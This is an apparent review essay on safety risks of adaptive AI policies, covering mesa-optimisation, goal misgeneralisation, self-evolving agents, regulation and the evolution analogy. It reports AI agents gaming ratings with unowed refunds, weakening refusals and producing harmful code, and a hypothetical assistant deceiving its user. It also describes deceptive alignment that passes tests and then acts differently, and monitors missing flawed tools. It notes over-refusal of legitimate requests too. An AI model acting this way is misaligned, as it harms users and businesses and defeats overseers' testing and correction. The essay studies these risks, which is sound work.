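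On Ant, the policy with the adjustable penalty exceeded the budget in 18.4% of episodes, compared with 35.6% for an earlier method trained on the same data. But it exceeded the budget by about 12 each time, against about 6 for the earlier method, so the average excess was about the same. Most of the reduction in violations remained when the penalty was switched off, with the same policy exceeding the budget in 21.0% of episodes. The penalty also starts at zero in each new environment, so it can't prevent damage in the first episode. Kwon and colleagues did not compare this method with SCARED or the shield.

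A policy that adapts by changing its weights needs a different safeguard. *SafeAdapt* (2026) first calculates a range of weights for which any policy provably meets the safety rules of the original task. After each training step on a new task, it moves any weight outside that range to the nearest allowed value. The guarantee covers only the original task, so the policy could still be unsafe in the new one.

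## The argument that adaptive policies are harder to make safe

SCARED and its shield limit the damage an agent does while it adapts, but they assume that the agent is adapting towards the goal its designers chose. Training may produce a learner that pursues a different goal. Even a system that starts with the right goal may become less safe as it gathers experience, and tests before release can only cover its starting state. These arguments are separate, and each has a reply.

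### A learner with a goal that nobody chose

In meta-learning, people write the reward for the outer loop, which then produces the inner learner, including whatever the inner learner works towards. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms for this problem. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, the paper calls training the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Programmers write the base objective, which is what training rewards. The network's own search aims at a mesa-objective, which nobody writes and which is whatever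 produced good scores in training.

Whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything, and its human designer did all the optimising.

Their example of a mismatch is a maze in which every door is red. The agent earns a point for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score equally well, so training cannot tell them apart. If the doors are then painted blue and the maze contains other red objects, the second agent will go to those. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the two objectives match inner alignment. Outer alignment is the task of making the base objective match what people actually want. (They also compare training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who may prefer not to.)

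"Risks from Learned Optimization" names RL² and Wang and colleagues' networks as the existing research that seems closest to producing mesa-optimisers. Ordinary training might produce an inner learner by accident, while RL² is designed to produce one. But RL² training scores only the total reward of each trial. In the red-door mazes, an RL² network could do well by learning to seek whatever has been rewarded so far, or by learning to search efficiently for red things. In a maze with blue doors, the first network would find that red objects give no reward and look elsewhere, while the second would use its strong memory and exploration skills to visit every red object.

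Whether RL² networks are mesa-optimisers is less clear, because a network can learn without searching. The "stay after a win, switch after a loss" rule adapts to a bandit without searching or representing an objective. Mikulik and colleagues showed that trained networks can behave almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent, but a network could do this either by searching or by converting its counts of past outcomes directly into an action. Hubinger and colleagues call their work speculative and accept that inner alignment is not a concern if mesa-optimisers are very unlikely. Later researchers mostly studied behaviour, which they can measure without settling this question.

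### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Trinh and colleagues' agent, which ran past the coin, had the same flaw as agents in an earlier study. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the term goal misgeneralisation for an agent that keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour $\tau$. One is that it is pursuing some reward function, and the other is that it is following some rule without a goal. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

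$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau),$$

which means that the explanation with a goal makes the behaviour more probable.

Langosco and colleagues found this flaw in feedforward networks, which are fixed policies, when they moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of CoinRun levels. An agent that ignores the coin still hits it fairly often. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun*, a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided monsters and lava better.

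The varied training levels taught the agent to jump over obstacles anywhere but didn't teach it to seek the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably.

Adding a little variety to training doesn't always solve the problem. In a maze game, agents trained with cheese in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a wider region during training, the agents improved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another version, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Their training hadn't shown them whether colour or shape mattered, and they chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases.

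In the last experiment, no other objective was a perfect stand-in for the goal. Agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training environments had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. Test environments had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward.

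### An adaptive agent with a bad guide

An agent trained to adapt can make the same kind of mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes in every episode, so the agent can't memorise it in training. It gains reward for a correct sphere, loses reward for a wrong one, and receives its past reward as an input. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone.

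The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it, collecting penalty after penalty, and did far worse than a policy that moves at random. It had the information to notice the problem, but its partner in training had always been right, so it had never needed to use its own penalties to judge a partner. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This failure was harmless, since an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1.

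A model adapting in context can pick up the wrong goal without further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher coped well with expressions containing one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first", and the model behaved according to the second rule. Current models are far more capable and may not make this mistake.

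The coin agent wasn't trained to adapt and the sphere agent was, yet both pursued the wrong goal, so the problem can arise without adaptation, and adaptation alone doesn't prevent it. Neither agent had trained in enough situations where the intended goal and the mistaken one led to different rewards. The suggested remedy for the sphere agent is to train it with a wider range of partners, including bad ones, which would reward it for checking whether following its partner's advice earns reward. Adaptation could then help, as it did on a small scale for the *CoinRun* agent that kept learning after the coin moved, although that agent relied on a method designed for the purpose.

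Another remedy is to keep every goal that fits the training data and let a person decide when those goals disagree. Shah and colleagues warn that this may make a system too cautious if it requires all the goals to agree. If the system instead averages over them, its behaviour depends heavily on the probability it initially gave each goal.

The stakes may still be higher for adaptive policies. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent causes only accidents, whereas one that competently pursues the wrong goal can cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. LocoFormer can walk after losing part of a leg, which is useful if the robot has the right goal. If it has the wrong goal, the same ability would let it keep pursuing that goal after damage that would often make a fixed policy fall over.

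A system that learns what people want may still not act on it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranged Alice's social life before the pandemic and learned the goal of booking restaurants. During the pandemic it knows that she prefers video calls, but it persuades her to go to a restaurant by falsely reassuring her about the risk. An assistance game avoids this by making the person's wishes the system's objective, but training would still have to instil that objective.

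### Rising scores and growing harm

A system that keeps learning can also cause trouble by changing the environment it learns from. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent that never stopped learning earned reward by chopping down trees. New trees grew faster when more were standing. At first the agent chopped poorly, so any improvement raised its reward. Once it was skilled enough, it cut down almost every tree, and its reward then stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not regrow once all were gone, it cut down every tree and could not recover.

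Many systems learn from a score that stands in for what their owners want. Suppose 100 customers a week contact a shop's service agent, and five are owed a refund of £30. Customers who get a refund give 4.7 stars on average and the others give 3.8. An agent that repeats whatever earned the best ratings will give everyone a refund. Its average rating will rise from about 3.8 to 4.7, but the shop will pay out £2,850 a week that it doesn't owe.

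Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated an agent of this kind over 100 rounds of customer service. The agent kept a record of its past actions and their ratings, and the researchers tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

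They also wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of earlier successes that pointed towards a bad decision. With these records, leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had scored well but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a patient had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, no model made an unsafe choice. The records were designed to mislead, so the rates measure how readily models follow a bad record, not how often such records arise in practice.

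### When harmless experience weakens refusals

Experience can weaken an agent's safety even when none of it is misleading. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven language models with frozen weights carry out ordinary tasks, such as finding things on websites or doing household chores in a simulator, and store short lessons from them. Every model then carried out more harmful requests than before on each of three test sets.

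A longer input can itself make a model less reliable, so as a control, the researchers replaced the stored lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that agents carried out when using a web browser.

| Model | No stored lessons | Stored lessons | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
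| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The lessons themselves therefore caused most of the change. They describe how to complete tasks but never when to refuse one, so they push the agent towards acting. Retrieving more lessons per request made the problem worse. In the online version, where the agents kept adding lessons, their behaviour deteriorated early and did not recover.

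Part of this increase comes from greater skill. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which a model behaved safely before the lessons and unsafely afterwards. On the household tasks, the lessons had mainly fixed the format of the model's output in 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the model had apparently been willing to carry out the request before but unable to. The range for the browser tasks was 0% to 17%.

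Storing records of harmful tasks they had carried out made the agents steadily less safe. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some legitimate requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks.

Shao and colleagues measured larger changes in agents that write code. One agent summarised its experience of three rounds of software repair and used the summaries as memory. Another redesigned its own sequence of steps to score better on programming problems. The researchers then asked both agents for harmful code, and tried adding a short instruction that told the first to treat its memories only as references and the second to pay attention to safety.

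| What changed | Outcome | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The redesigned sequence generated three answers and picked the best. For a harmful request, the most detailed answer was also the most dangerous, so the sequence was less safe than it looked.

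Systems that retrain their own weights deteriorated more gradually. Shao and colleagues tested models that invent programming problems and train on their attempts to solve them. Safety declined steadily over 200 training steps, though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its original level. An agent trained to operate a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and its wariness of phishing websites.

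An agent can also adopt harmful code that other people wrote. Researchers hid dangerous code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn these into tools for their own use. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the samples. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0%.

### A comparison with agents that don't update

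Most of these studies compare an agent with its earlier self, but *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents, one that could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools and one that could not. Both worked as a personal assistant for a fictional user, with access to email, health records and finances. The updating agent first did a series of ordinary tasks that encouraged it to be faster or more thorough. The researchers then switched off its updating and gave both agents new tasks, each of which they could complete safely.

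The updating agents completed 47.2% of the new tasks and the fixed agents 35.7%. The updating agents also failed on safety in 43.9% of 720 tests, while the fixed agents never did. This contrast is exaggerated because the researchers searched for tasks on which the updating agent failed and its fixed partner did not. Across all 3,435 versions of the tasks that the search produced, the updating agents failed on 32% and the fixed agents on 24%. Both failed on 591 versions, only the updating agent on 514, and only its partner on 242. Even these figures may overstate the gap, since the search kept revising tasks to find one. Das and colleagues also note that the results don't represent all the ways an agent might develop.

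The failures still show how a useful habit becomes dangerous. An agent that had learned to combine information from several sources for one task treated this as a rule for every task, and so disclosed private details to people who did not need them. Another wrote a tool that made removing sensitive information optional, although it had been the default. Tools caused the most failures.

Das and colleagues trained a monitor on one model's reasoning, and it flagged 56 of 79 harmful outputs along with 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory procedures, but only 55% of those that came from tools, because an agent can call a flawed tool without reasoning about the flaw.

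The best reply to this evidence is that the deterioration depends on what a system stores and how heavily it relies on that information, both of which designers control. The remedies tried so far were mostly a sentence or two of instructions. They helped, but none restored the original level of safety without a drawback. These studies also test language-model agents that write notes to themselves, using designs that reward completing tasks. They provide little evidence about robots that adapt their gait through memory, where harm usually comes from falls or collisions.

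### What a test before release can cover

A fixed policy is easier to test because its response to an observation doesn't depend on what came before. Suppose an agent can receive 100 different observations and doesn't choose its actions at random. Testers can check a fixed policy completely with 100 tests. If an adaptive policy's action depends on its last five observations, they have to check $100^5$, or ten billion, sequences. Nobody can test a real system exhaustively in either case, since a camera can produce far more than 100 images, but memory increases the number of cases left untested.

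Safety is also harder to assess when a model's weights keep changing after release. A lawyer writing in Mint argues that an evaluation before release shows only what a model could do when it was tested. Regulators often judge a model's capabilities by its size or the computation used to train it, but a small model that continues to learn could become far more capable than either suggests. The lawyer cites a model with one billion parameters that went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70% after training on its own notes.

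The usual reply is that developers can return a system to a state they have tested. If an agent's weights are frozen, clearing its memory restores the version that passed the tests. If its weights have changed, developers can restore a saved copy of the earlier ones, which is more reliable than trying to retrain the model back to its original behaviour. They can also freeze the changed version and test it again before allowing wider use, as Das and colleagues did with their updating agents.

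How often a system needs rechecking depends on how it changes. The safety of Shao and colleagues' self-training models declined gradually, so a developer who tested them every ten steps could have stopped training at a chosen limit. Their customer-service agent would have passed a test after 50 rounds and failed one after 60. Testing every ten rounds would have caught the change, but only after the changed agent had served up to ten rounds of customers. Clearing its memory more often would have limited the damage, but would also have erased everything useful it had learned.

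A more troubling objection is that a system might behave differently when it is being tested. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser works out what training rewards and complies only to avoid being modified. It would then look for signs that training was over. Memory could let the system work out the training objective before training has corrected its goal, and having more memories than it ever had in training would be a sign that it was in real use. A test on an agent with an empty memory would miss this, so testers would need to fill the memory with realistic experience first. The argument is speculative, as is the rest of their analysis.

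### How regulators treat systems that go on learning

Medical regulators met this problem early, because they approve a device in a particular form and software changes often. In its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers for a plan that sets out the changes they intend to make, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. According to the device-design firm StarFish Medical, the guidance covers models that update automatically as well as those that people update by hand.

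The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that identify people from biometric data. A provider must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment, and must repeat it after any "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. According to the Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system counts as new, and so needs a new assessment, if its intended purpose changes or if a change may affect its compliance. The Digital Omnibus has since amended Article 43, and the Commission's page still shows the earlier wording, so the details may differ.

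Article 15 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs become the input for its later operations. Providers must also monitor their systems after release, partly because of the risks of continued learning, according to a recital on the same site.

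These rules suit changes that a developer can foresee. For example, a hospital's image-reading software might retrain every quarter on pictures from new scanners, with a fixed test that each version must pass. The rules suit an agent in an unfamiliar environment much less well, because it is allowed to adapt when nobody knows what it will need to learn. A developer would not have listed "give refunds to get better ratings" as a planned change. The developer could still set limits on what the agent may do, whatever it learns, and test them in advance. But under the version of Article 43 on the Commission's page, providers assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves, except biometrics, so often no outside body would check whether the limits were adequate.

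It is also unclear how broadly the rules apply. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This wording doesn't mention weights, so it might cover an agent that adapts only through its memory. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, points out that a system can also move into a higher risk category when someone puts it to a new use. It adds that this is hard to judge for general-purpose models and agents, whose intended purpose is hard to define.

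The column in Mint proposes to deal with such uncertainty through liability. Once developers had built safeguards that survive continued learning, the organisations that use the models would be strictly liable for any harm, much as a household is responsible for the wiring beyond its electricity meter. That division would work best when harm comes from what users choose to teach a model. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agents became less safe after harmless use because of how their memory worked, and the developer usually designs the memory.

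## How far the comparison with animals and evolution holds

In this comparison, evolution is the outer loop, which changes the genome over many generations, and a lifetime is the inner loop, in which one animal learns from its own experience. An instinct is a fixed policy, and learning makes an animal's policy adaptive. Animals learn all their lives, and many cope with surroundings their ancestors never met, which encourages people who favour adaptive policies. People who distrust such policies point to humans, whose goals have drifted a long way from what evolution selected for.

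Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the comparison as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\ B_0{:}B_K), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \text{environment}).$$

$\phi$ is the genome. It sets the starting states of $A$, which learns by observing, and $B$, which learns by acting, as well as $M$, a controller that switches between the two. $A$ and $B$ change $K$ times during a life while $M$ stays the same, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the whole life went. Meta-learning has the same structure, but the comparison holds better in some places than in others.

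### When learning beats instinct

*On the Evolution of Learning* summarises a 1991 argument by the biologist David Stephens that learning is an advantage when conditions differ between generations but stay regular within one. If nothing ever changes, an instinct does just as well without the drawbacks of learning, and if the past gives no information about the future, there is nothing to learn.

A small example gives the same result. Suppose that each day one of two foods is nourishing and the other is worthless. An animal with an inherited preference eats well on a share $q$ of days. A learner eats whatever was good yesterday, so it eats well on the share $w$ of days when the good food is the same as the day before. Learning also carries a daily penalty $c$, so the learner does better when $w - c > q$. The table uses $c = 0.1$.

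| The good food | Instinct ($q$) | Learner ($w - c$) |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Changes between generations, not within a life | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Changes at random every day | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Lange and Sprekeler's bandit gave the same pattern, with not learning best at both extremes.

Eliassen (2009) modelled foraging animals that must decide when to leave each patch of food. Some learned the quality of their habitat from earlier patches, some followed inherited rules, and some had perfect information without having to gather it. Learning was most efficient when chance played little part in what an animal found, and when the habitat varied little over time or space. But efficient learning isn't always valuable, because in a habitat that hardly varies, an inherited rule could include from birth the same accurate estimate that a learner soon reaches.

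Learning does have a cost $c$ for animals. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reports that the larvae of fruit flies bred for better learning competed less well when food was scarce. Two years later, Mery and Kawecki found that flies that had formed long-term memories were more vulnerable to drying out. Learning also takes time, during which a young animal makes mistakes and depends on its parents. Dupoux and colleagues point out that organisms without brains still make up most of the world's living matter.

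Instincts can fail in unfamiliar environments, much as fixed policies do. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this leads them to the sea, but beside a lit road it leads them inland. Learning can fail in new environments too, because animals learn from internal signals such as pleasure, and something new, such as an addictive drug, may trigger the signal without benefiting the animal.

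### How learning can help evolution find an instinct

Learning can be useful even when the environment is predictable. In the Baldwin effect, when animals learn a behaviour during their lives, that behaviour can more easily evolve into an instinct, even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an organism with 20 possible connections in its brain. It benefits only if all 20 are set correctly, and only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations is correct. Each connection has its own gene, which makes it present, makes it absent or leaves it open. An organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections during its life, and keeps the right combination if it finds it.

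Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favour partly correct genomes. The simulated evolution never solved the problem without learning. With learning, an organism with ten correct genes and ten open connections has only 1,024 combinations to search and about a 62% chance of finding the right one. With 15 correct genes and five open connections, it needs 32 tries on average. Organisms with more correct genes therefore tend to do better, and evolution can improve the genome in steps. The last few connections tended to stay open, because an organism with three open ones finds the answer in about eight tries and gains little from a better genome.

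Hinton and Nowlan's result depends on two assumptions. The organism must recognise the right combination when it finds it, which requires informative feedback. The problem must also be hard to solve without learning, and they deliberately chose an extreme case. They say that biologists who think evolution usually has gradual paths to follow will find the effect of little interest.

Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that the simulation showed how easily selection favours the ability to learn, not that a learned behaviour becomes innate. They then estimated how often a learned behaviour does become innate in the same model, and found that learning could make this far more likely.

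For artificial agents, the Baldwin effect suggests that an inner loop may help training even if the best final policy is fixed. The benefit should be greatest when the outer loop searches by trial and error, as evolution strategies do. Gradient descent should benefit less because it usually has a direction to follow, although it also gets stuck when rewards are all zero, as MAML did in Xiong and colleagues' test.

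### Do brains learn to learn?

In *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949), Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of short problems in which they chose repeatedly between two unfamiliar objects. Within each problem, the same object always had food under it. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. After a few hundred pairs, they usually needed only one try, staying with the first object if it had food and switching if it didn't. The objects were new each time, so the monkeys had learned how this kind of problem works. But like most tests of RL², the experiment tested them on new examples of a familiar kind of problem.

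In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues suggested how a brain might learn to learn. In their theory, dopamine, a chemical that signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected, slowly changes the connections in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead. Activity circulating through those connections then does the fast learning, without further changes to them. The theory places both processes within a single lifetime, with evolution as a third, slower process that produced them.

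Networks that learned to learn have reproduced several findings from animal experiments. In one, monkeys chose between two targets whose rewards sometimes swapped. After a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons responded to the other target as if that had changed too, before the monkey had tried it. A network that has learned how the task works can do this, but a simple learner that keeps a separate value for each target can't.

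A resemblance between a network and a brain is only indirect evidence. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori and colleagues tested the theory by intervening in the brains of mice. The mice chose between two options whose chances of reward changed without warning, and over many sessions they became better at using recent results. Connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, need a particular enzyme to change. When the researchers blocked this enzyme during training, the mice did not get better at this across sessions. Blocking it in expert mice did not impair their learning from trial to trial, but shutting down the area's activity did. This is what the theory predicts if changing connections are the outer loop and activity is the inner one.

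Other evidence suggests that this isn't the only way brains learn quickly:

- **Other areas can do the job.** Rudebeck and colleagues (2013) destroyed cells in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys but spared the nerve fibres that pass through it. The monkeys could still adjust when rewards swapped.
- **Connections can change quickly.** Bittner and colleagues (2017) showed that a neuron in a mouse's hippocampus, an area important for memory, can begin to respond to a particular place after very few visits, because its connections change.
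- **Some fast learning is specialised.** Garcia and Koelling (1966) found that rats that became ill after drinking learned to avoid the taste but not the lights and sounds that came with it. Rats that received shocks learned the reverse. Evolution seems to have built in expectations about which causes go with which effects.

Brains seem to adapt both by changing their activity, as RL² does, and by changing their connections, as plastic networks do. This gives little reason to prefer one kind of adaptive policy to the other.

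### Where the comparison breaks down

Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the human genome is too small to list the brain's connections. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 300 trillion connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need about $10^{16}$ bits, over a million times what the genome can hold. The genome must instead contain compact rules for building a brain. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* describes genes as setting coarse features that experience then refines.

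In RL² and MAML, by contrast, the outer loop sets every weight, so the network has room to memorise its training tasks, which may partly explain why meta-learned networks overfit to them. Pedersen and Risi's plastic networks were closer to biology, but they still had one rule for every 32 connections, which is far less compression than the genome's.

Many animals can walk, hide or find food soon after birth, and Zador credits this mostly to innate wiring that evolution refined. On this view, training a network resembles evolution more than an animal's learning, and an animal's skill in a new place may owe more to its innate wiring than to its ability to learn. Zador's argument therefore doesn't favour learning in general.

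Meta-training differs from evolution in that a designer samples the tasks and resets them, giving the agent several attempts at each. An animal lives once, among other species that are also evolving, and some mistakes kill it, so evolution selected strongly against fatal exploration. An outer loop that leaves out the scores from the first few episodes has no such effect, so an agent trained that way may lack an animal's caution.

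**Connections between living neurons change by more complex rules.** The ABCD rule computes each change to a connection from the outputs of its two neurons at that moment, but the connections in Bittner and colleagues' mice linked events that were seconds apart. Other changes depend on chemicals such as dopamine, and many occur only at certain ages. For example, six-month-old babies can tell both monkeys and people apart by their faces, but by nine months they have largely lost this ability with monkeys.

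**Bodies, development and culture also help children learn.** Newborns see poorly and move many muscles together. Dupoux and colleagues describe this as a built-in curriculum because it simplifies what the baby has to learn first. Babies also prefer to look at faces, and a simple detector for a dark T-shape on a light background is enough to produce this preference. Later they copy other people and follow spoken instructions. So when a child learns quickly in a new place, the inner loop is not the only cause.

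### What AI should borrow

Dupoux and colleagues want AI to copy the whole arrangement. People would write only the environments and the fitness score. An outer loop would find the starting states of the two learning systems and of the controller, which chooses what to attend to and when to explore, plan, act or replay memories. The environments would start simple and become more varied and less predictable.

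The paper also proposes that the controller should stay fixed throughout the agent's life, so even this very adaptive agent would have a fixed policy for deciding how to learn. People acquire new ways of learning at school, which seems to count against a fixed controller, but the paper suggests that one could still support learning from instruction and imagination.

The plan is a sketch, and training would need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of experiences, because a whole life provides only one data point for the outer loop. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. They also say that current models learn essentially nothing after release, and they treat adaptation during use as a minor variation on a rigid system, which understates what models can do with frozen weights. For example, GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3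 in about half as many actions as people needed.

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues against copying evolution's search to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Engineers who wanted to fly studied wings and airflow rather than running generations of automated search over body plans. Byrnes adds that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as software that recognises images, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles.

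As part of this argument, Byrnes wrote that, as far as he knew, no learned learning algorithm had produced state-of-the-art results. Since then, DiscoRL's learned update rule has matched or beaten the best existing algorithms on its benchmarks. But people still designed the agent and the form of the rule, so the result falls well short of finding a learning algorithm from scratch.

Byrnes does favour borrowing from the brain. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which can learn almost anything, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and rewards. According to the article, research on how the steering subsystem guides the learning subsystem is likely to be useful for AI safety. Under this proposal, people would borrow from the brain that evolution produced but design the rewards themselves.

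### Does the human case show that learners escape their goal?

Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to illustrate mesa-optimisers, networks that pursue goals of their own. Natural selection favours genes with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning they leave more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives. Yet people use contraception, and hardly anyone competes to donate sperm or eggs.

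In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares argues that people don't aim at genetic fitness. Few would give up their enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a mechanism that served their genes better, and parents would go on loving their children if the children somehow no longer had genomes. Soares expects little disagreement about this. The disputed claim is that an AI whose goals included human values only in the way that human values include genetic fitness would produce a bad future. Soares argues that a small mismatch between goals grows once a system leaves its training conditions and optimises hard, because the best outcomes for two similar goals can be very different.

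Soares and others have also used the human case to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.

Byrnes objects that the comparison gives evolution the wrong role. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and an adult's behaviour to that of a trained model. In his version, engineers play evolution's role, but they understand much of what they are building, whereas evolution had no understanding.

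Quintin Pope objects to the comparison with evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In most species, animals lose everything they have learned when they die, but human culture preserves some of what people learn. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than the genome. Pope concludes that humans leapt ahead because they found a way to avoid an enormous waste of learning, and that AI developers do not repeat this waste.

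Pope also argues that ancient and modern people are separate training runs on different data, since each person learns afresh from birth, rather than one group being "trained" and the other "deployed". To reproduce the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective ignored human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer loop, and leave it unsupervised.

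In most of today's meta-learned agents, the outer loop does far more optimisation than the inner loop, which is the reverse of how evolution and lifetime learning compare in humans. AdA's outer loop ran for 100 billion steps, while its inner loop lasts minutes. An agent that kept learning for years after release would be much closer to the human case.

The argument about separate training runs is less reassuring for adaptive policies than for fixed ones. If a frozen policy misbehaves in a new environment, the cause is its training. A system that keeps learning is like a modern human in that new data shape what it comes to value, as ratings did for Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent.

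Critics also dispute Pope's account of evolution, which *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls misleading. Animals do pass on some of what they learn. Chimpanzees, for example, copy one another's ways of getting food, so culture alone doesn't separate humans from other species.

Byrnes (2025), in *Sharp left turn discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions, but thinks Pope leaves out half of what drives progress. People pass ideas on, but they also discard bad ones and build on good ones without limit, and Byrnes thinks Pope omits this second part. Human brains have barely changed in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without outside help. In early 2025, Byrnes thought public AI models did not yet discard and build on ideas in this way to any significant degree, but models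 have improved greatly since.

He then restates the warning without natural selection, using an imaginary designer called Ev. She wants people to spread their genes, so she gives them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, where they behave as she hoped. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games, contraception and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. The drives still work, but people have changed their world so much that the drives no longer produce the behaviour she intended. Because Ev is a designer, this version avoids the objection that AI has designers and evolution had none.

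The story shows only that a designer could be surprised. Byrnes notes that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace judge the human case more favourably. There are about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so human genes have done very well by population size. The opposing argument is that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, and a large population is no evidence that people try to make their own genes more common. The two sides use different measures of success, and evolution has no stated goal that would settle which is right.

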